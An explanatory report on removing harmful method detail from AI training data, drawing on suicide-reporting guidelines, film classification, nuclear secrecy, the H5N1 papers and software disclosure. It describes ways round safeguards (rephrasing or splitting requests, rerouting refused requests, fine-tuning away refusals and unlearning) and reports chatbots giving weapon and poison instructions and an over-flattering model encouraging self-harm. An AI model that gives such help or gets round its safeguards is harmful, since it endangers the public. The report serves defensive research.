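# Filtering detailed descriptions of harmful methods out of AI training data

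## What filtering method detail means and why developers consider it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from more text than anyone could read. Nearly all of it is harmless, but a small part explains how to do serious harm, such as making a weapon or ending a life, clearly enough for a reader to follow. Some developers search for these passages and remove them before training so that the model never learns what they contain. Published research on this practice has focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and within that group mostly on biology.

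Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it has both good and bad uses. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, said in *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 Financial Times article in The Irish Times, that what helps one person create a biological weapon also helps another create the antidote or the vaccine. A filter therefore nearly always removes some useful knowledge, and a developer has to decide which text it can do without.

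### How a language model comes to know things

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token from the ones before it, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the training program records an error of −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows large as *p* approaches 0. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce that error. Modern models repeat this process over trillions of tokens. They learn facts without anyone entering them by hand because facts help with prediction, just as knowing chemistry helps a person guess how a chemistry sentence ends.

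This arithmetic is the basis for filtering. A document that the developer has removed contributes no error, so training does not adjust the model's parameters to fit it. But the model may still learn the same facts from another document, or piece them together from several that look harmless on their own. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem whether unsafe abilities can emerge from text that a filter has passed as benign.

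Pretraining text comes largely from the web. Many developers then run a shorter stage, called midtraining or annealing, with a larger share of high-quality and specialist material. For example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch to test a filter for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project of the nonprofit lab EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. They trained the models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with extra instructional and domain-specific documents. They filtered both sets because a filter on the web crawl alone would miss harmful material in the specialist sources.

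In the last stage, fine-tuning, the developer trains the existing model further on a much smaller, chosen dataset, which teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline certain requests. Fine-tuning can also add knowledge, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that removing knowledge later is hard. If that is right, the easiest way to keep a piece of knowledge out of a model is to filter it out of the data before pretraining.

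### Method detail and topic

Method detail is information specific enough to help someone carry out a harmful act. The topic is broader and includes anything someone might write about the act, such as the fact that it exists and why it is dangerous.

For example, a text about hollandaise sauce can contain different levels of detail. It can name the dish and mention that people eat it with asparagus. It can explain the principle, that egg yolk keeps tiny drops of melted butter suspended in a little water and lemon juice. It can list the ingredients. It can give quantities and steps: three yolks, about 200 grams of butter, a bowl over barely simmering water, and the butter added in a thin stream while the cook whisks. It can also explain how to rescue a split sauce by whisking it, a spoonful at a time, into a fresh yolk in a clean bowl.

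All of that is about hollandaise, and a search for the word would find every passage. But someone who has read only the name and the principle could talk about the sauce and would still probably ruin the first few attempts. The quantities, the order of the steps and the instructions for rescuing a failed sauce enable a reader to make it. For harmful methods, a news report of an attack, the text of a treaty or a health agency's explanation of why a substance is dangerous belongs at the same end of the range as the name and the principle. Method detail is the amounts, the sequence and the fixes.

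The ingredient list falls in between, and how much it reveals depends on the reader. A trained chef could make the sauce from the ingredients alone. Similarly, some of the specialists in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* thought chatbots could be especially dangerous when used by people who already understand laboratory work and need help only with the logistics. A rule built around novices will let through some text that a professional could use.

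Topic is also much easier to detect than detail, because a program can search for words. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* started from a list of terms that indicate the topic. Its stricter form removed every document containing two or more of them, whether the document was a manual or harmless background. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter, so much of the published evidence concerns filters much broader than "method detail" suggests. Casper and colleagues, who surveyed the experiments, judge that removing whole scientific domains gives more durable protection than removing niche topics.

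### Why the concern is current

Chatbots have already given users this kind of detail. In April 2026 the New York Times reported that scientists had shared transcripts in which chatbots explained how to make and use biological weapons (the article also ran in The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, 2026). One of the scientists, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, had been testing an unreleased product for an AI company. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or bioweapons in the summer of 2025. According to Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers accurate, and the Journal put the instructions at the level of a high-school student. OpenAI banned the users without notifying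 the authorities. It told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons and that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests. In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases of researchers who had used Claude for work on viruses and toxins that could also support weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts and did not assert that anyone intended harm. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* notes that chatbots may create a new risk or may only make public information easier to find, and that Relman told the Financial Times scientists have reached no consensus on the level of risk.

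A method-detail filter is aimed at people without training who ask for steps, like the ChatGPT users. The Claude users in Anthropic's cases were working scientists, and in the bird flu case Anthropic judged that Claude's help had been mainly clerical. Removing detailed methods from Claude's training data would hardly have slowed these scientists down.

### What developers do instead, and where it falls short

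Most safeguards now in use act after the model has learned harmful methods. In refusal training, people (or another model) rate a model's answers, and fine-tuning pushes the model toward the highly rated ones, so that it learns to decline a request for help making a weapon. This works well for ordinary users, but the model still holds the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and that a little more training brings them back. Users can also get past a refusal without changing the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people sometimes obtain harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. In the blog post *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's researchers argue for filtering on the grounds that a model that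 does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help with one, even if it never refuses.

Developers also put checks around the model. A classifier, a program that scores how likely text is to belong to some category, screens each request and answer and blocks those that score too high. Staff watch for suspicious accounts and close them, and some companies reserve their strongest biology features for vetted users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates input and output filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and remain vulnerable to some attacks.

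Anthropic's first case shows a weakness in these checks. In May 2026 its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for virus research, and investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developers had built a fallback that sent any request Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Although the classifier had stopped the original requests, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partner services that keep no record of conversations, and Claude helped edit write-ups of the same virus research.

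Judging intent is even harder. Two of Anthropic's five cases involved toxins that could be made into medicines or weapons, and the classifier let most of that work through by design. Anthropic concluded that in such areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that trusted-user programs are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. Filtering the training data doesn't solve this problem, and it is less selective than a classifier on requests because vaccine researchers lose the same knowledge as everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reduce this loss. A filtered model can still use information it is given during use, so a company that controls its model could connect it to a specialist database for trusted users only.

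Another approach, unlearning, tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. In one version, circuit breaking, developers train the model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual internal activity but ordinary text still does. The model then gives poor answers on the harmful subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) state in *DETER* that fine-tuning can rapidly reverse unlearning and that filtering the pretraining text is more resistant. O'Brien and colleagues found in the earlier literature that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently defeat methods meant to resist tampering. In their own tests, even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking.

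### Why open weights raise the stakes

Companies with closed-weight models keep them on their own servers and let people use them only through a website or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the parameters, also called weights, and anyone can download them, run them and train them further. When people run the model themselves, their requests never reach the company, so the checks in the previous paragraphs that depend on seeing those requests no longer work. Casper and colleagues recommend publishing classifiers together with the model, but users can leave them switched off. Refusals are also easy to remove with further training. The same researchers count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

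A developer also can't take back an open-weight release. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same for everyone who has downloaded its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month according to Casper and colleagues. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written at the Chinese organizations Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe it as a defining feature of the field that a closed model can be opened later but an open one can never be closed. They add that one person who strips out the safeguards can pass the altered copy to many others.

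Keeping every model closed would avoid this, but it would sacrifice a lot. Tse and colleagues write that open models let hospitals and firms keep their data on the premises, and that they allow outside audits, research that requires direct access to the parameters, and versions for languages that large companies neglect. But running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and skill, so they expect the risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

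Filtering appeals to open-weight developers because its effect is part of the weights, so there is no separate component to switch off. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a realistic aim is to make that retraining expensive. Closed developers also have some reason to filter. Pearl points out that other companies can secretly train cheaper models on a leading model's answers (called distillation) and often publish the results as open weights. A closed model that never learned the detail cannot pass it on this way.

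Developers' early filters for web text targeted profanity and toxicity, and blocking adult and toxic websites is still common. Filters for CBRN knowledge came later. OpenAI's 2025 model card, quoted in Goldman's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), mentions reusing such filters from GPT-4o. By contrast, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed adult content and personal data but left detectors for individual harms to future work.

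A developer must first write a rule about which details the model should not learn. Health authorities that advise on the reporting of suicide, film classifiers, nuclear regulators, boards that review pathogen research and software security teams all faced that choice long before AI companies did, so their experience is the natural place to start. The developer then searches the training text for documents that break the rule, and either deletes them or confines what the model learns from them to a part of the model that the developer can switch off. The fine-tuning data needs the same screening. After training, the developer tests what the model has lost and kept, and tries to restore the lost knowledge as an attacker would. It needs those results to judge whether the protection justified the loss of useful and open information.

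## Learn from suicide reporting and film classification

News editors covering a death by suicide face the filter designer's problem on a smaller scale. The death may matter to the public, but some details could help a reader in crisis copy it. The World Health Organization (WHO) has advised journalists on this since 2000. It prepared the fourth and current edition of its advice, *Preventing suicide* (2023), with the International Association for Suicide Prevention.

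WHO wants stories about suicide to include information on where to find help, ideally at the beginning. Anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. The association's website lists services in other countries.

### What WHO asks reporters to leave out and put in

WHO's list has eight things to avoid and six to do, and its main concern is the method. It advises reporters to leave out the method, the location, the contents of any note, and photographs or links that would reveal these things. If an editor decides to mention the method anyway, WHO recommends doing so once, in the middle of the story, and in the most general terms possible. For some methods, it specifically warns against giving quantities or explaining how the person obtained the means, since such details can turn a mention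 of the method into instructions. It also asks for extra care with unusual methods because sensational coverage can spread them.

WHO also advises against leading the news with a suicide, repeating the story unnecessarily, or blaming the death on a single cause. It discourages language that makes suicide seem romantic or normal.

Reporters should include facts about suicide and its prevention, and accounts of people who came through a crisis. WHO advises them to lead with the facts and avoid "myths versus facts" lists where possible, because readers tend to remember the myths.

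WHO accepts that newspapers will cover some suicides because editors will judge them too newsworthy to ignore, and it describes the task as balancing the public's "right to know" against the risk of harm. It treats the belief that talking about suicide encourages it as a myth, since an open conversation can give a person other options or time to reconsider. Avoiding the subject would also leave misconceptions uncorrected. But WHO wants coverage to be moderate, because flooding a community with it can do harm even when it is educational.

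### Evidence that reports lead to copying

Researchers call copycat suicides after a report the Werther effect, after a 1774 novel by Goethe whose hero dies by suicide. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies that counted suicides before and after media reports. Its main results use the 20 studies, out of 31, with the lower risk of bias. After reports of a celebrity's death by suicide, suicides in the population rose by 13% (14 studies; 95% confidence interval 8% to 18%) over a median follow-up of 28 days. Where researchers had tracked the celebrity's method, deaths by the same method rose by 30% (11 studies; 18% to 44%).

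The 30% is a rise in deaths by one method, which usually accounts for a limited share of all suicides, so it does not mean 30% more deaths overall. Nor can an editor use it to work out how many deaths deleting a sentence would prevent. None of the pooled studies graded articles against the reporting guidelines, so the researchers could not compare detailed stories with careful ones.

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest three ways in which a report could do harm. Readers may identify with the person who died, come to see suicide as an acceptable response to difficulty, or learn of a method and then choose it. Only the last depends on method detail. Because total suicides also rose, they think the spread of information about methods does not fully explain the effect.

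Each additional article about suicide in general was associated with a 0.2% increase in suicides, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. This is weak evidence that the subject alone does little harm, because it comes from only five studies, which mixed harmful and helpful stories and had a median follow-up of one day.

WHO describes two studies that examined the content of stories. In Australia, Pirkis and colleagues found that suicides increased after repetitive stories that reported methods and reinforced public misconceptions. Gould and colleagues studied clusters of youth suicides in the United States and found that the first death in a cluster was often linked to newspaper stories that were more prominent, explicit and detailed. These stories differed from others in several ways, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from the method detail.

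Something other than the reporting could explain the rise. A famous person's death may distress people however newspapers write about it, and an economic downturn could increase suicides at the same time. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that the studies they reviewed could not test causation. They also saw signs that researchers had not published some celebrity studies that found no effect. The 13% rise fell to 10% when they added the studies at serious risk of bias, and also when they kept only one of three studies about the same celebrity. Stack's earlier review of 55 studies found an apparent effect in only 36% of cases, although Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues criticize it for ignoring the quality of the studies.

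Several patterns are hard to explain as coincidence, though. According to WHO, the increase usually peaks within three days of a report and levels off after about two weeks. When Austria's largest newspaper covered one celebrity's death, suicides rose more in the regions where more people received the paper. WHO also argues that these deaths are additional, because if the reports had only hastened deaths that would have happened anyway, suicides would later drop below normal by a similar amount. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, reviewed 108 papers and judged that the vast majority point to a causal link. A causal effect is the most likely explanation, but its size varies with who died. The 2020 analysis put the increase at 17% after an entertainer's death and 8% after another celebrity's.

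### Whether guidelines change anything

Austrian newspapers had been heavily covering one kind of suicide. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote reporting guidelines and campaigned for the papers to follow them. *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting*, by Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, reports that the coverage changed markedly and that suicides and attempts of that kind fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of the year, then stayed low. According to a 2024 scoping review of prevention measures, the number fell from 19 to 3. WHO reports that Vienna's overall suicide rate fell by 20%. Austria's national rate also fell after repeated distribution of the guidelines, most clearly in regions where the media cooperated closely.

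Nineteen cases is a small number, and they came at the end of a rise that began in 1984, so some fall was likely anyway. The scoping review describes causation as unconfirmed and notes that one of the Austrian evaluations found no significant association between clusters of suicides and media reports. Still, chance is a poor explanation for a decline that lasted for years.

Evidence from other countries is less impressive. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries that compared the periods before and after guidelines were released. The share of stories that left out the method was about a third higher afterwards (risk ratio 1.33; interval 1.15 to 1.53; 12 studies). Only three studies counted deaths, and their pooled result was 3% fewer suicides (interval 16% fewer to 11%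 more). So newspapers change what they print, but it remains unproven that this saves lives across countries.

Newspapers also follow the guidelines unevenly, which makes the effect on deaths harder to detect. The Austrian study found the largest fall in deaths, while the Canadian guidelines, which some journalists opposed, did less well. Scotti Requena and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from several of the original studies, think cooperation with the media explains much of the difference. They planned to test this but couldn't, because many studies did not describe any efforts to promote the guidelines.

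Some journalists have also resisted the guidelines because they consider the evidence too weak to justify changing how they report. The press-freedom objection would be stronger if the guidelines had legal force or banned the subject, but most are voluntary and leave the decision to publish with the editor. Editors who follow them usually leave out a few facts that the public can do without.

### Stories of coping

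The Papageno effect, the protective counterpart of the Werther effect, is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who abandons thoughts of suicide when others remind him of alternatives. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues introduced the term in 2010 in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, after analyzing 497 media items. They found that suicide rates fell in areas where many people saw stories about someone who had overcome a crisis.

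Researchers can test stories of hope and recovery in randomized trials, but testing harmful coverage that way would be unethical. Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, pooled eight trials with 2,350 participants. In one, some people read about a man who got through a suicidal crisis with help, and others read an article of similar length about residents annoyed by a local infrastructure project. Among people who were already vulnerable, the recovery stories reduced suicidal thoughts by about a fifth of a standard deviation (–0.22; interval –0.39 to –0.04). The stories had no clear effect on suicidal thoughts across all participants (–0.06) or on willingness to seek help. The trials measured suicidal thoughts, not deaths, and followed people for four weeks at most.

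*Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men*, a 2026 review, found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts in any of its five randomized trials, including one of a television documentary about men who had coped with crises. But WHO cites a hip hop song whose title is the number of the US crisis line. In the 34 days when the song got the most attention, the line received over 9,000 more calls than expected, and there were 245 fewer suicides, a fall of 5.5%.

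### How British film classifiers treat imitable behavior

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which rates films and videos in the United Kingdom, makes similar judgments about fiction. It looks for "imitable behaviour", meaning dangerous acts that viewers might copy. It consulted 12,000 people for its latest guidelines, in force since May 2024. The BBFC (2024) reports that suicide and self-harm had become the public's second biggest concern, behind sexual violence.

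More detail generally means a higher rating. Under the BBFC's guide to suicide and self-harm, scenes in films rated 12A or 12 should be brief and undetailed, and should either be unpleasant to watch or end reassuringly. A film rated 15 can show more, as long as the film as a whole does not endorse the act. More detailed scenes, or ones with an ambiguous message, will probably need an 18. Examiners also consider detailed portrayals of criminal and violent techniques when they set a rating, according to the BBFC's *Imitable behaviour*.

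The board usually raises a rating before it cuts anything. When a more restrictive rating is not appropriate, it cuts dangerous behavior that young people are likely to copy. It also cuts or rejects works that, taken as a whole, actively promote illegal behavior. At 18 it holds that adults should be free to choose their own entertainment, but it makes exceptions for material that risks harm, including "particularly dangerous novel information" about suicide or self-harm. This echoes WHO's caution about unusual methods. A film that shows something new might add much more to what viewers could already do than one that shows something widely known.

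The board also considers how a film treats its subject. *The Iron Claw*, a 2023 film about a real family of wrestlers, includes two deaths by suicide. Examiners found the scenes too detailed for a 12A, though fairly brief and without novel information. The film also shows the dead brothers together in an idyllic afterlife, and the board says that content that romanticizes suicide can require an 18 or even intervention. It chose a 15 because the film handles the afterlife scene sensitively and appears to present it as a grieving brother's imagination.

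Examiners can disagree about judgments like this, as they did about the rating for *Words on Bathroom Walls*, a drama about a teenager with schizophrenia. Senior staff then watched it and favored a 12A. The board also showed it to a panel of child-welfare experts and a panel of young people, and both agreed with that rating. The board learns from such consultation what people find acceptable, but not whether a cut or a higher rating prevents harm.

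### What carries over to training data

WHO and the BBFC both allow discussion of suicide but restrict the detail. A developer who followed them would keep text that discusses suicide and remove the passages specific enough to act on. A keyword search would not achieve this. WHO's guide names several methods and types of location while explaining what journalists should leave out. A filter that counted listed terms, like the stricter one in *Deep Ignorance*, would probably delete the guide and much of the research on suicide prevention.

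Deleting prevention material and recovery stories along with the methods would be a serious loss, because some people will tell a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts. A model that has learned about warning signs, crisis lines and how others recovered can offer them something useful. The measured benefit of recovery stories is small, but they pose little risk, so a developer has little reason to delete them. Filtering out methods doesn't teach a model to respond well to a person in distress, so the prevention material matters even if the filter works perfectly.

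An editor can also delete one sentence, or a film examiner can ask for a few seconds to be cut, and the public still gets the rest. A filter that drops whole documents can lose a long, useful text because of one paragraph.

A rule for filtering training data should give less weight to context than film classification does. A film that presents an act as terrible may put viewers off copying it. But a model that learns the steps of a harmful method from a disapproving text may be able to repeat them without the disapproval.

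### Where the comparison fails

A news story reaches many people who did not ask for it, a few of whom may be in crisis, while a chatbot usually answers one person who has asked. Most of what makes celebrity coverage dangerous, such as the person's fame and the repetition, is absent from that conversation, so the 13% and 30% figures are no basis for predicting the effect of a chatbot's answers.

In other ways a chatbot could be worse than a news report. Someone who asks for a method is far more likely to be at risk than the average newspaper reader, and can ask follow-up questions that no article would answer. WHO reports a growing number of case studies in which people used online message boards to learn about methods, and message boards are much more like chatbots than newspapers are. News can also prompt people to look for methods, as when internet searches for them increased greatly after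 sensational coverage of a celebrity's suicide in India. A news report's effect usually fades within weeks, but a model keeps what it has learned for as long as anyone runs it.

The BBFC uses age ratings to let adults watch films it keeps from children. A pretraining filter can't vary access by user, so it can't make an exception for a counselor.

The biggest difference is in whom the rule is meant to stop. WHO says that suicidal people are often ambivalent and that acute risk is often short-lived. A person who can't find a method at the worst moment may therefore never look again, even if the information exists elsewhere. Someone planning to attack others with a weapon may search for months, and will try another source when one leaves out a detail. So the evidence from suicide reporting supports filtering self-harm methods much more strongly than filtering CBRN knowledge. For weapons, the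 closer precedents are the rules that nuclear regulators and pathogen researchers wrote with determined readers in mind.

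## Learn from nuclear secrecy, pathogen research and software security

Governments, scientific journals and software companies have tried to keep dangerous details from capable people who were looking for them. Some kept the details secret permanently. Others cut them from a publication and planned to share them privately with people who needed them, or withheld them until a defense existed.

### Nuclear weapons and the "born secret" rule

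US law on nuclear weapons takes the strictest approach. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, classifies all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as Restricted Data unless the government has removed it from that category. Information that fits the definition is secret as soon as someone writes it down, even if no official has stamped it and the writer has never worked for the government. Only people with a government clearance may see it.

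In 1978 *The Progressive*, a US political magazine, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear energy and weapons. Morland pieced together from public sources what the article presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb. According to *U.S. v. The Progressive*, the magazine's managing editor sent the draft to the Department of Energy on February 27, 1979, and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Department officials decided that the draft contained Restricted Data, and the government sued to stop publication. That March, the press lawyer Goodale pointed out in *Born Classified* (1979) that the government did not have to show that anyone had ever classified the information or taken it from a government office.

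In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction the same month. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes heavy industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster by sparing it some dead ends. He considered wrongly allowing publication, which might contribute to nuclear war, much worse than wrongly banning it, which would damage press freedom.

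The magazine then asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the injunction because the key ideas were already public. According to Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it anyway. A private citizen, Charles Hansen, explained the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that too. The government gave up, the appeals court vacated the injunction, and The Progressive ran the article in November 1979.

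The injunction delayed publication by about eight months, but by suing over the draft, the government signaled to every reader that Morland had got something right. No higher court ever ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. Still, the case is a poor guide to how well nuclear secrecy works overall. The leak revealed general ideas, and any engineering detail that the law has kept secret for decades would never have produced a famous lawsuit.

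### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. The unaltered virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to Nature.

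US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on research open to misuse, what should happen to the papers. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, notes that the board had no legal power over the journals. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that in December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the papers should appear only without the information others would need to repeat the experiments. The board wanted the world to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which scientists had been unsure of, but not how to make it do so. A filter that removes method details from training data tries to make the same distinction.

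The board's chair said that people with a legitimate need to know should still get the details, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, but nobody had a way to deliver them. Science and Nature had agreed in principle to the cuts only if the US government created a system for doing so, as Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported. No agency was willing to take on the job. Board member Ken Berns, quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*, said redaction could not work because "there wasn't a good international mechanism" for sharing the details with those who needed them. After a WHO meeting in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication.

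The board reversed itself when it met again on March 29 and 30. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. After Kawaoka and Fouchier clarified their results, the majority believed that the altered viruses were not both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not help anyone do harm soon. They also expected the data to improve surveillance in countries where the virus circulates, and feared that withholding it would damage the cooperation that pandemic planning depends on.

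The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that health agencies could use the data soon, and worried that it might distract from mutations arising in nature. Both sides wanted a secure channel for sensitive findings.

Nature published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, 2012, and Science published Fouchier's in June. The cuts never took effect, but the dispute delayed both papers by months. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, also agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. Eighteen experts had read the full text, questioned the authors and heard from security specialists, and they still split 12–6 on whether it was detailed enough to be dangerous. That is discouraging for anyone designing a filter, because a classifier has only the text.

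US policy has since shifted from editing papers to deciding which experiments to fund. The board had argued for this because the dangerous knowledge already exists by the time a manuscript is written. Under the 2013 rules for funding H5N1 work, a project could qualify only if its results were likely to be shared widely.

The current policy dates from July 20, 2026, and replaces rules from 2024. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), it bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that could seriously harm society and that aims for or risks certain outcomes, such as easier spread, in any biological agent. An independent body reviews borderline projects, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes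 the change and thinks it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

The new US policy on high-risk pathogen research also has critics. In 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, warns that the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall sees it as an attempt to scare scientists away from all infectious-disease research. Forty projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

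### A toxin sequence held back for an antitoxin

In October 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported finding a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in about 40 years, in bacteria from a baby with botulism, a paralyzing illness. They believed existing antitoxins did not work against it, so they left its genetic sequence out of their two papers to keep anyone from making the toxin before an antitoxin existed, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*.

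The researchers themselves chose to withhold the sequence. Their leader, Stephen Arnon, asked the Journal of Infectious Diseases to omit it and the editors agreed, KNKX (2014) reported. Arnon said the decision followed consultation with the US government, according to Medical Xpress' *US researchers withhold data in botulism study* (2013). In a letter to the journal, *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, Korch (2014) denied that this review of the manuscript had led to any recommendation to withhold the sequence or any condition on publication. The health reporter Helen Branswell wrote that the editors felt obliged to tell other scientists about the toxin quickly and planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin was ready. Fouchier, who had been through several such disputes, asked why they had not waited.

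The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) waited two years for the bacterial strain, then found that the antitoxin already in the government's emergency stockpile neutralized the toxin well, according to GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014). Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014.

The sequence had stayed secret for about 14 months, and there is no public sign that anyone misused it. But the secrecy made the alarming claim that was its only justification harder for others to check. The slow handover of the strain probably delayed the correction more than the missing sequence did.

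### Software flaws and shrinking deadlines

Someone who finds a security flaw in software usually tells only the vendor and perhaps a few trusted helpers, then publishes the details once the vendor has fixed it or a deadline has passed. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. The deadline stops vendors from leaving their customers exposed indefinitely. In October 2000, CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates such reports, adopted a policy of publishing flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists, with exceptions for unusually serious or trivial cases (CERT/CC, 2000).

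Project Zero, Google's team that looks for software flaws, long gave vendors 90 days to fix one before publishing its details, plus 30 more for users to install the patch. In July 2025 the team announced a trial in which it would reveal within about a week that it had found a flaw, naming the product and the deadline (Willis, 2025). Customers would know that a problem existed, but the method of exploiting it would stay private.

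Waiting to disclose a flaw protects users only if attackers don't find it in the meantime, and AI has made it much more likely that they will. In April 2026 the Linux maintainer greg k-h (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. *security-bugs* (Peisach, 2026) quotes a May exchange in which Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed treating any security bug found with AI as public. The project adopted the idea that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*.

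The rule is now in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, which explains that several researchers tend to find such bugs at about the same time, often on the same day. The developers no longer keep these bugs secret, but they still keep some secrecy about the method. Finders must keep the code that triggers the flaw off public lists and give it to maintainers privately if they ask.

Project Zero and Anthropic shortened two of the best-known disclosure deadlines in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would drop the extra 30 days and publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it. The limit falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws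 and 45 for others, for reports made on or after January 1, 2027. Anthropic gave the same reason, that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another.

They disagree about what to do once a patch is out. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so holding back the explanation creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic will still wait 30 days, down from 45, before publishing the explanation, to give users time to install the fix. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a vendor who is making progress can also get a 14-day extension to the deadline.

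Shorter deadlines also have drawbacks. Vendors told Project Zero that an abrupt change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers, so the team is making the change in steps. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects software maintainers to "burn out and give up". They already have more to fix than ever. The security firm VulnCheck has counted 100,000 new flaws in 2026, more than double the total for 2025.

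### What people learn only by doing

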